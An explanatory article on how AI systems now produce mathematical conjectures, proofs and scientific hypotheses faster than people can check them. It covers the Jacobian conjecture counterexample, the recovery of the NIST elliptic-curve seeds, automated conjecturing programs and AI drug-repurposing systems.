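# Cheap AI conjectures and expensive verification in mathematics and science

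## How mathematical and scientific claims are made and checked

Mathematics and the sciences advance when people propose claims and then find out whether they are right. For most of their history, proposing claims was slow enough that checking could roughly keep pace. AI systems now produce conjectures, proofs and scientific hypotheses far faster than people can read them or laboratories can test them, so mathematicians and scientists have to choose which unproven claims to examine and how much to believe the rest. Anyone who supervises an AI system faces a similar problem whenever its answers are much easier to produce than to check.

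A *conjecture* is a precise mathematical statement that someone proposes as probably true but has not proved. A *proof* derives a statement from axioms and earlier theorems by steps that admit no exceptions. A *hypothesis* is a proposed explanation or prediction about the world that observation or experiment can test. A *candidate* is any proposed answer that nobody has checked yet, such as a conjecture, a purported proof, a hypothesis or a design for a new molecule. A *check* is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate. Checks range from multiplying two numbers to running a ten-year clinical trial, so knowing that a candidate "passed" means little without knowing which check it passed.

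The Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that dates from 1939, has been through several of these procedures. It concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn a list of *n* numbers into another list of *n* numbers using only addition and multiplication. Such a map has a number at each point, called its Jacobian determinant, which is calculated using calculus. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, meaning that different inputs close to it always give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he credited to the company's model Claude Fable 5.

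### Four kinds of check

The cheapest check is a computation on an answer that somebody has supplied. Alpöge's counterexample is a single map,

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z ),

and a reader with pencil and paper can confirm that it does what he said. Showing that the determinant equals −2 everywhere is "a tedious but simple calculus exercise", as Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, puts it. The rest is arithmetic. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both come to −1/2, and the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are zero. The point (0, 0, −1/4) gives the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), and since two inputs share one output, nothing can reverse the map. All this takes perhaps half an hour by hand and almost no time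 on a computer. It refutes the conjecture completely in three dimensions, and in every higher number too, because one can add further variables and leave them unchanged. It does not explain why such a map exists, and it leaves the two-dimensional case where it was.

Few proofs can be checked with a single calculation. Longer arguments can be checked with proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a *formal proof*, which is a proof written in a precise computer language. Lean is the language most used for AI-generated mathematics; Isabelle is an older one. A run usually takes between seconds and hours, and anyone who has the file can repeat it. Most of the work is in writing the file, though this was a small job for the Jacobian counterexample. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its Isabelle version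 20 July 2026, the day of Alpöge's announcement, and Lean versions appeared the same day. When a proof checker accepts a file, the formal statement follows from the system's axioms, but someone still has to read that statement to check that it matches the claim people care about.

Most published mathematics has been checked differently, by an expert (a journal's referee or a colleague) who goes through the argument looking for a step that fails. This can take anything from hours to years, and it establishes that a competent person looked hard and found no error. In November 2004 the algebraist Mel Hochster announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions. In *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, Hochster (2004) acknowledged that at least five incorrect proofs had already been published, and said he had therefore spent about a hundred hours since August checking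 every detail. He concluded, "It is correct," but it was not. On Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* an editor reported an email from Hochster in January 2006 saying that Dean's talks on the proof had never taken place and that she was still trying to repair a flaw. A talk page is weak evidence, but the report is consistent with the two-dimensional problem remaining open.

Long proofs are even harder for experts to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales presented a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of experts to review it. After five years, according to Discover's *Top Mathematics Stories of 2003*, the panel had found no irreparable error but was still not sure that the proof was right. Hales turned to proof-checking software, and in 2014 he and a large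 group of collaborators finished a formal proof.

Hypotheses about the world need experiments, because reasoning alone cannot establish what a drug does in a patient. A test on cells in a dish may take days, an animal study months, and a trial in people years. Much of that time is spent waiting for something to grow, react or fall ill, so extra staff do little to shorten it. The result is also weaker than a proof, because it shows only that a prediction held within some margin of error, in one sample and under particular conditions. An effect can appear by chance, or a bad reagent can hide a real one. A laboratory that doubts the finding has to pay to repeat the experiment, whereas a mathematician who doubts Alpöge's map only has to redo the algebra.

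This order reflects typical costs, and there are exceptions. Five years of refereeing is longer than most experiments.

### Why finding an answer can cost more than checking it

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), they find a factor on the twenty-third attempt. Checking a friend's answer of 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking widens quickly as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 50-digit primes by the school method takes about 2,500 single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do almost instantly, but recovering the primes from their product by trying every whole number in turn would take at least 10⁴⁹ attempts. Much better factoring methods exist, but they also slow down badly as the number of digits grows, and the encryption system RSA relies on that.

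The pair 83 and 97 is a *certificate*, which is extra data supplied with an answer that lets anyone confirm it quickly. Computer scientists use certificates to define a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question such as "does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The definition puts no limit on how hard the certificate is to find. Another class, P, contains the questions that a computer can answer within the same kind of time limit without a certificate. Whether P and NP are the same class is a famous question, and Cook remarks that most people believe they are not. If most people are right, there are problems whose answers are easy to confirm but which no method can always solve quickly.

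Alpöge's map was also much harder to find than to confirm. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could be a polynomial of degree as high as 18, and about 1,300 of that polynomial's coefficients must all be zero, while each coordinate of the map has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map, although confirming it is extremely quick.

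The two-dimensional case of the same conjecture is a universal claim with no known short certificate. It concerns every polynomial map of the plane whose determinant is a non-zero constant. A single counterexample would disprove it and would be as easy to check as in three dimensions, but no example can prove it. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* credits Guccione and colleagues with a 2022 proof that at least one of the two polynomials in any counterexample must have degree 108 or more. In July 2026 B. Helali reported computer-assisted work that would raise the bound to 125, but asked for outside review before anyone treats the result as established, since it depends on an earlier reduction being complete and correctly transcribed. Infinitely many degrees lie above either bound, so only a general proof could establish the conjecture, and nobody can say in advance how long the shortest proof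 is or whether one exists. Kraus published a flawed proof of the two-dimensional case in 1884, 55 years before Keller posed it as a problem.

Many scientific claims are also universal. The claim that a drug is safe covers everyone who will ever take it, but a trial includes only some of them.

### A hard search with an easy check: the elliptic-curve seeds

Software uses digital signatures to confirm who sent a message. One of the most common signature methods, ECDSA, does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve. The curves relevant here are the solutions of an equation y² = x³ − 3x + b, where one keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a list of recommended curves. Each value of b came from running a *seed*, an arbitrary 160-bit number, through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the output.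 The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. If it secretly knew of a rare class of weak curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve in that class. The suspicion that it did so had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

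The best lead came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had produced the seeds. He remembered hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact words. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reproduces his recollection. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 for the missing sentences. Any guess could have been checked at once by hashing it, but none matched because the seeds had not come from a phrase.

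*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase story, and the model found the answer in under 30 minutes. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes the steps, based on Anthropic's account. Claude guessed that the original program had used an ordinary 1990s random-number generator, like those supplied with the C programming language, and wrote a scanner to look for traces of one. Some of the seeds had a zero at the front of every 32-bit block, a pattern that the C function lrand48 always produces but that would occur by chance about once in 5,810 cases. Generators of this family multiply their current state by a constant, add another constant and keep the remainder, so they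 can be run backwards as easily as forwards. The seeds of the best-known curves preserve fewer bits of each number, so for those Claude first recovered the hidden state with lattice reduction, a standard algorithm, and then ran the generator back to its start. The starting values were clock readings, in seconds since 1970, from between May 1997 and April 1998.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked the claim by writing his own version of the procedure in the programming language Go. For P-256, the most familiar of the curves, the certificate amounts to two numbers. If the generator starts at 871696354, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and its output is cut into 20-byte pieces, the 1,842nd piece is the published seed. The chance of hitting that seed by luck is below one in 10³⁶. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and 8,000 pieces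 for each would make about 500 billion seeds, out of more than 10⁴⁸ that a 160-bit number allows.

That settles where the seeds came from, but it takes an argument as well as a computation to determine whether anyone chose them with a backdoor in mind. The original program passed over some seeds that would have given usable curves, including the 876th in the P-256 run, and neither Valsorda nor Anthropic knows why. Somebody could therefore still have chosen among start times and usable seeds. Valsorda's generous upper bound allows for any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable seeds, which gives about 30 bits of freedom, or a billion options. The attack that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described as conceivable used 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options. This argument doesn't rule out a weakness common enough to affect one curve in a billion,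 but such a weakness would also have had to escape 25 years of public study. Anthropic concludes that a deliberate backdoor is now much less plausible, which is a safer reading than Cook's claim that the discovery showed there was none.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In these two years, AI made candidate results much easier to produce, but it made some kinds of checking easier than others. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a summer in which AI models seemed to offer proofs of decades-old conjectures every week. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Routine work also sped up. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on tasks that would once have taken him weeks. Checking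 a supplied answer by computation was already easy, and formal proofs took much less work once models could help write them. Expert reading sped up less, since AI can point to suspect steps but a person who wants to understand a hard argument still has to work through it. Experiments sped up least, because AI can't make cells grow or patients respond faster. The Decoder also reports that at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao warned that proofs, once scarce, could start arriving faster than people can review them.

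## Programs that propose mathematical conjectures

Computers have helped to propose conjectures since the 1980s, long before they could prove much. Most of the programs generate many candidate statements, discard those that fail a quick test, and pass the rest to people. They differ in how they generate candidates and which tests they apply.

### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s, makes conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Its conjectures relate *invariants*, numbers that depend only on how a graph is connected, such as the number of vertices or the diameter (the greatest distance between any two vertices, counted in edges). According to DeLaVina's *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, the first version stored up to about 200 graphs, with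 the values of up to about 200 invariants for each, and wrote out inequalities of three forms: I ≤ J, I ≤ J + K and I + J ≤ K + L, where each letter stands for an invariant or the number 1. An inequality that held for every stored graph became a conjecture unless a filter removed it. One filter deleted inequalities that followed from two others, as I ≤ K follows from I ≤ J and J ≤ K. Another deleted a conjecture about a special class of graphs if the stored graphs outside the class satisfied it too.

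These filters took up more than half of the program, and too much still got through. Fajtlowicz explained that he held many conjectures back because he could not estimate their value and did not want to publish too many that were true but trivial. In the 1990s he and DeLaVina, then his student, built a version around a stricter rule, which he called the Dalmatian heuristic. Larson and Van Cleemput, in *Automated Conjecturing I*, later rebuilt it and stated it exactly. Suppose the program wants upper bounds on an invariant α and already holds the bounds u₁, …, uᵣ. It keeps a new conjecture α ≤ u only if

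1. α(O) ≤ u(O) for every stored object O (the truth test), and
2. u(O) < min{u₁(O), …, uᵣ(O)} for at least one stored object O (the significance test).

The program then removes any older bound that is no longer the best for any stored object. Each surviving conjecture must alone be the best for at least one stored object, so there can never be more conjectures than stored objects.

An example of the rule uses three properties of a graph. The *domination number* is the smallest number of vertices one can choose so that every other vertex is next to a chosen one. The *matching number* is the largest number of edges one can choose so that no two share a vertex. The *radius* is the distance from the most central vertex to the vertex farthest from it.

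| Graph | Domination number | Half the vertices | Diameter | Radius | Matching number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: a centre joined to four vertices | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Path of four vertices | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Spider: a centre with three legs, each two edges long | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

When the store contains only the star and the path, "domination number ≤ diameter" passes both tests. So does "domination number ≤ half the vertices", which is tighter for the path, and the diameter bound stays because it is tighter for the star. The next conjecture, "domination number ≤ radius", gives the exact value for both graphs, so it replaces both earlier bounds. But it is false, because the spider has domination number 3 and radius 2. Once somebody adds the spider to the store, the radius bound fails the truth test, and "domination number ≤ matching number" gives the exact value for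 all three graphs.

Larson and Van Cleemput's program made that last conjecture from four examples found by an automatic search through small graphs. The conjecture is a known theorem and not hard to prove. When they took the matching number off the list of invariants, the program produced three new conjectures. They recognised two as true, and Ryan Pepper refuted the third with a graph of 24 vertices. With Pepper's graph added to its examples, the program made 14 conjectures. Stephen Hedetniemi, who co-wrote the standard reference on domination, found counterexamples to four of them and pointed out that a fifth fails for graphs with one or two vertices, which the automatic search had skipped. A sixth follows from a well-known result. The program needed only a handful of examples to make these conjectures, but evaluating most of them required specialists.

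Some of Graffiti's conjectures proved valuable. In 1988, Fan Chung published a proof of one, that the average distance between vertices is never more than the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. By the early 2000s, the numbered lists contained about a thousand announced conjectures, and DeLaVina counted about eighty papers inspired by them, some by leading mathematicians such as Paul Erdős and László Lovász. That is roughly one paper for every dozen conjectures, although Fajtlowicz had already selected which ones to announce. A later descendant, TxGraffiti, automates some of this selection. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024), it looks for inequalities that hold with equality for as many stored graphs as possible and lists the sharpest first.

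### Matching digits: the Ramanujan Machine

The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as π and e. Many of its candidates are continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside one another without end. One that it found is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …)))).

Cutting the formula off after one, two, three, four and five terms gives 3, 2.75, 2.7222, 2.71875 and 2.71833, which approach e = 2.71828…. The program calculates many fractions of this kind, along with simple expressions containing the constant, to the same modest number of digits and looks for values that agree. It then recalculates the matches to more digits.

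The extra digits matter because some matches are accidents. Suppose a program compares a billion formulas with one constant, using only the digits after the decimal point. If the fractional parts of the formulas' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each formula has about one chance in 10⁸ of matching the constant to 8 digits, so the expected number of accidental matches is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10. At 12 digits it is 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.001, or one accidental match in a thousand such searches. Testing the formulas against many expressions multiplies the number of comparisons, and every tenfold increase requires one more digit to keep the expected number of accidental matches the same.

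The calculation assumes that the values are evenly spread, which is not always true for formulas that people find natural. The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not one. Number theorists can explain this near miss, and others in similar ways, although the arithmetic above would make it a remarkable coincidence. Agreement to a hundred digits therefore makes a formula very believable but does not prove it. The formula for e has a short proof. After k terms the denominator is k × k!, which turns the continued fraction into the series 3 − 1/(2!·1·2) − 1/(3!·2·3) − 1/(4!·3·4) − …, and a little algebra shows that the series adds up to e.

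### Small models that point to a pattern

Both programs search a family of formulas that a person chose in advance. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues used machine learning for an earlier step, finding which quantities belong in a conjecture. They trained a small model to predict one property of a mathematical object from many others, and measured how much the prediction changed when each input changed slightly. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) credit the method with leading to a theorem about knots and a conjecture in algebra.

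For knots, the model predicted the signature, a whole number that comes from algebra, using measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. A few of those measurements accounted for most of the prediction. Mathematicians used this to conjecture an inequality, found counterexamples to their first version, and proved a corrected one that took another geometric quantity into account. The algebraic work concerned the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which dates from the 1980s and which OpenAI resolved in 2026.

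### Generators built on language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write conjectures in any area that has a literature. The simplest approach is to ask for variations on known theorems. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) took 40 files from Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, and prompted OpenAI's o3 model to write as many theorems as possible that were "similar but not identical" to those in each file. They used each round's new statements as material for the next, for up to 15 rounds. Of the 12,289 statements, 10,950 were valid Lean. Lean's exact? command, which searches for an existing theorem that immediately proves a statement, found none for 4,130 of the valid ones. Aesop, an automatic proof routine, failed to prove 3,776 of those.

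About 31% of the output, or 3,776 statements, passed every filter, and 108 of these came from one file containing a single theorem. Passing does not show that a statement is true or new. Nobody knows how many of the 3,776 are true, because both tools fail to prove a false statement just as they fail to prove a hard theorem. A result that has been in textbooks for decades counts as new if Mathlib lacks it. Onda and colleagues mainly wanted practice problems for training AI provers, and the filters are good enough for that. They later proved several of the statements in topology.

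A program can ensure that its conjectures are true by keeping only those it proves. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) describes a Conjecturing-Proving Loop in which one model writes conjectures, another makes up to 16 attempts to prove each, and Lean checks the attempts. Proved theorems go into a library that both models read before the next round. Kasaura and colleagues compared this loop with a simpler one in which the model writes a statement and its proof together.

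They also worked out why separating the two jobs should favour harder theorems. Let s be the chance that the model writes a given statement and r the chance that one attempt at proving it succeeds. The probability of finding the theorem is proportional to s·r for the simple loop and to s·(1 − (1 − r)ᴺ) for the loop with N attempts. Take two statements that the model is equally likely to write, an easy one with r = 0.5 and a hard one with r = 0.02. The simple loop finds the easy one 25 times as often as the hard one. With 16 attempts, the chances of proving them are nearly 1 and about 0.28, so the ratio drops to less than four. However, the program spends more effort on each statement and proves fewer theorems overall.

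The experiment supported this. Kasaura and colleagues gave the model definitions of three little-known kinds of set in topology, under meaningless names so that it could not recall the literature, and tested whether it would find a particular published theorem. The theorem is that the set of points shared by two α-open sets is also α-open. With equal computing budgets, the loop produced an average of 106 theorems per run and found the target in 5 of 20 runs, while the simple loop averaged 328 theorems and never found it. The reported p-value of 0.024 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.047, so the evidence for the difference is modest. Every theorem the loop kept was true, but the experiment did not test whether the other hundred or so in each run were interesting.

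*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to produce conjectures that a researcher might want to work on. The system starts from published papers or a broad open problem. One group of AI agents proposes a statement with partial arguments for or against it, and another group checks those arguments for errors. Each argument must come with a list of what it assumes, what it establishes and what is still missing. In one example, an argument shows that two versions of an optimisation step produce nearby points, provided that both points stay inside a certain region. A proof that they stay there is still missing. The system keeps a conjecture only if the arguments make real progress towards settling it and leave a definite gap.

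Long and colleagues then gave QED, a separate automated prover, five hours on each of 100 of these conjectures, without the partial arguments. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of the 54 to technical difficulty and the other ten to defects in the statement, such as a missing assumption. They do not count the refutations as failures, because they consider a precise statement with a checkable counterexample useful. That is fair, but their system had already tried to remove conjectures it could settle itself, and QED still settled nearly half of the 100 within the time limit. The results also do not show how many of the 35 proved statements were new to the literature. Long and colleagues say explicitly that passing their checks does not guarantee that a conjecture is true or that it was open.

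PatternMiner, a system built by Zeng and colleagues, automates what Davies and colleagues did by hand. An agent turns a broad question into a prediction task, generates examples with mathematical software, trains a small model on them and examines which features the model relies on. The agent then writes a conjecture, compares it with published results and searches for counterexamples, adding any it finds to the training data. It can attempt a proof at any point. Zeng and colleagues ran PatternMiner on five problems from a well-known list that Richard Stanley published in 2000. Each problem is to explain why the numbers in a particular family are never negative.

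The agent's work on Kronecker coefficients, which count how often one kind of symmetry occurs inside a combination of two others, was the least productive. Each coefficient depends on three partitions, which are ways of writing a whole number as a sum. The trained model relied mostly on the largest term in each sum, which led the agent to an inequality that was already known. The agent guessed that a similar inequality would hold for the two largest terms, but a counterexample refuted this. On a second problem, the agent studied a test for when certain geometric counts are zero. It kept finding cases that the test missed unless the test included five dimensions, then six, then seven, and apparently would have continued this way. The researchers told it to look for a construction that covered every size at once, and it proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough.

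About 205 sessions produced theorems on four of the five problems, and Zeng and colleagues found no counterpart for these theorems in the literature. One of them settled two conjectures that other mathematicians had posted in August 2026. Another, about combinatorial invariance, became obsolete when OpenAI resolved the whole conjecture. Their summary lists seven conjectures that the system generated itself, of which it proved two, refuted two and left three open. LeanConjecturer generated thousands, far more than this system, but somebody had examined each of these seven.

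Looking inside the trained models seems to have helped. In one comparison, two agents saw the same predictions and each wrote a rule for choosing a valid move. One agent also saw how part of the model worked, and its rule succeeded on 214 of 249 new pairs of examples, compared with 174 for the other agent's rule.

### What a program can test

A good conjecture is true, nontrivial, new and fruitful, meaning that settling it would help people prove or understand other things. Programs can partly test for the first three qualities. Checking truth requires a proof or a counterexample, and most of the statements in these experiments had neither. Triviality depends on the prover, so a statement that aesop couldn't prove in 2025 may be routine for a model in 2026. Checking novelty depends on how much of the literature the program can search and interpret correctly. PatternMiner's agents sometimes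 misapplied published theorems because they missed conditions stated elsewhere in the same papers.

Fruitfulness is harder to judge, because it depends on what mathematicians later do with a conjecture. A false conjecture can still be fruitful. The Jacobian conjecture, which is false in three dimensions, occupied algebraists for decades. Larson and Van Cleemput argue that there is no criterion for the value of research outside the mathematical community, and that the only way to judge it is to ask the people who would use it.

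Some researchers have tried to automate the judgement anyway. In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a model score candidates for how fundamental, novel and significant they were, then ran 20 of them through Lean filters like LeanConjecturer's. All 20 passed, which Wong and colleagues take as a good sign. But because the filters rejected nothing, they did not separate good candidates from bad ones, and a false, uninteresting statement could also have passed.

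LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026), in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, hid 61 theorems from 12 papers and had a model generate 793 conjectures from different parts of the surrounding text. A second model scored each conjecture from 0 to 1 for quality and for agreement with the hidden theorem. When the generator had all the context, its conjectures averaged 0.93 for quality but only 0.61 for agreement. On a separate set of 15 conjectures, the second model's quality scores had a correlation of 0.60 with an expert mathematician's. They differed from the expert's by 0.27 on average and tended to be higher. With one expert and 15 conjectures, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.85. The second model was also given the hidden theorem, which nobody has for a conjecture that is actually new.

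Tests with a known answer are much easier to run. In *Conjecturing*, Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) took 457 problems, mostly from competitions, and removed the answers. GPT-4.1, already an old model, wrote a formal statement containing the right answer 79% of the time when it was given the answer and 27% of the time when it had to guess. This measures a real skill, but it doesn't test whether a model can find a question worth asking, because people had already chosen the questions. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set unpublished research problems for AI systems, has looked for a way to measure that ability. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), its organisers call finding interesting conjectures at least as important as proving them, but say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure it.

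### Are good conjectures now scarcer than proofs?

Zeng and colleagues believe that "conjecture scarcity" is becoming the constraint as proofs become plentiful. They cite Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, for the claim that proofs are becoming plentiful, but the claim about conjectures is their own. The bottlenecks Tao lists all come after a proof exists: verifying it, writing it up readably, refereeing it and working it into the body of theory.

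*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a set of comments by mathematicians on an AI result in geometry, notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Those lists took people decades to compile. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) predicts that if formal checking comes to require few resources, people will put more of their effort into choosing important problems.

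The yields refute the claim if it is about unproved statements in general. From 40 files, LeanConjecturer produced 3,776 statements that its tools could not prove, and most of the runs stopped only because they reached the 15-round limit. The yields are much weaker evidence about conjectures that mathematicians would care about, because none of the four experiments had independent mathematicians judge how interesting the new conjectures were. The inputs are more informative, because they show that people had chosen the direction before the programs began. PatternMiner started from Stanley's list, MECA from research papers and a private collection of open problems, and the Conjecturing-Proving Loop from definitions that its authors had picked because mathematicians already considered them important.

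Mathematicians still have good problems to solve. One question on Stanley's list is what the Kronecker coefficients count, and PatternMiner's work on them recovered known bounds but did not answer it. OpenAI's October release has probably shortened some lists of open problems. Problems that are both worth solving and within reach of current provers could run short first, a narrower shortage than "conjecture scarcity" suggests.

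According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted in July 2026 that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. A contributor to the unit distance remarks also guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions. PatternMiner's results make this more plausible than LeanConjecturer's did a year earlier. But without an accepted measure of interest, the surest way to find out whether a program's conjectures are interesting is still to publish them and see, over years, what mathematicians make of them, as worked for Graffiti.

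## AI-proposed hypotheses in science and what it costs to test them

Software that proposes scientific hypotheses is also older than language models. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a robot that generated all its hypotheses from a formal computer model of yeast, designed experiments, ran them with its own equipment and used the results to choose the next ones. Adam identified twelve yeast genes responsible for particular chemical reactions. Systems built on language models draw on published papers instead, so they can propose a drug or a mechanism in almost any field, but most of them leave the experiments to people.

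### From papers to a shortlist

Google announced Co-Scientist, which runs on its Gemini models, in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. A scientist types a research goal in ordinary language. One part of the system searches the literature and writes hypotheses, partly by staging debates. A second part looks for errors and earlier publications, a third compares hypotheses in pairs, and a fourth combines or rewrites the better ones. The system then repeats the cycle.

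The comparisons produce Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. A hypothesis's rating rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses. In chess, a player rated A should score 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against a player rated B, so a player with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and found that the ratings kept rising as it used more computing time. But a language model judged those comparisons, so the rise shows only that later hypotheses did better in that model's judgments.

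Experts were less impressed. For 11 of the goals, the biologists who had set them ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but its lead was small, since the average across all four is always 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say the sample is too small for reliable conclusions.

### What happened in the laboratory

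Robin, from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, uses a similar ranking and also analyses the results of experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The table covers both systems' drug candidates as far as their first test in cells or organoids (small clumps of tissue grown in a dish).

| System and task | Shortlist | Drugs tested | Result |
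|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist: existing drugs for leukaemia | 30 drugs | 5 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist: drugs with no earlier evidence against leukaemia | 3, chosen by experts from a ranked list | 3 | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist: liver fibrosis | 3 targets, chosen by experts | 3 | 2 reduced scarring |
| Robin: first round | 30 drugs | 5 | Y-27632 improved the cells' uptake of debris |
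| Robin: second round | A new set of drugs | 10 | Ripasudil improved it most |

Co-Scientist's search covered 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or about 78,000 pairings. Oncologists then chose which of the top 30 leukaemia drugs to test, so the success rate reflects their judgement as well as the system's ranking. The leukaemia tests also had no comparison group of drugs picked at random, so it is hard to say how many successes to expect without AI.

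The strongest result in the first row was for binimetinib, a melanoma drug, which worked on most of the leukaemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But in an earlier trial it had done little for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, and tests on cell lines cannot show whether that would help.

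KIRA6, the success in the second row, is also less convincing than it looks. It inhibited one leukaemia line by half at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect in non-cancerous control cells took 180. But two of the other three leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to stop those cancers would harm the control cells first.

The liver test did compare Co-Scientist's picks with a researcher's. In *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 drugs, including three that Co-Scientist had recommended. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that two of those three worked, while neither of the two picked by Gary Peltz, the Stanford professor leading the work, did. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If two of these five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 3 times in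 10. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that a handful of papers had already linked one of the successful drugs to liver fibrosis.

Robin began with 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. Its top-ranked idea was to help cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and it then read about 400 more papers to find drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments. An earlier paper had already shown that Y-27632, the drug that succeeded in the first round, had the same effect in some retinal cells. Ripasudil, which succeeded in the second, is a glaucoma drug approved in Japan. In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the uptake of debris 7.5-fold, but in a human analysis of the same data the increase was 1.75-fold. Analysts have to choose which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can affect the conclusions, so someone has to check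 the analysis even after the experiment is done.

*Nature* published the papers on both systems on the same day in May 2026. According to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), the published version includes tests in retinal cells derived from human stem cells and a second candidate, KL001, that has never been given to people. These results come from FutureHouse, and Peltz is a co-author of the Co-Scientist paper, so neither set of results is an independent replication. Nature Asia notes that Robin's treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Ripasudil has so far treated conditions at the front of the eye, and *Fibrotic Remodeling in Retinal Vascular Diseases* describes getting drugs of this kind to the back of the eye, and keeping them there, as a continuing problem. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants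 succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that most of the hypotheses were simple claims that a particular drug would work for a particular disease.

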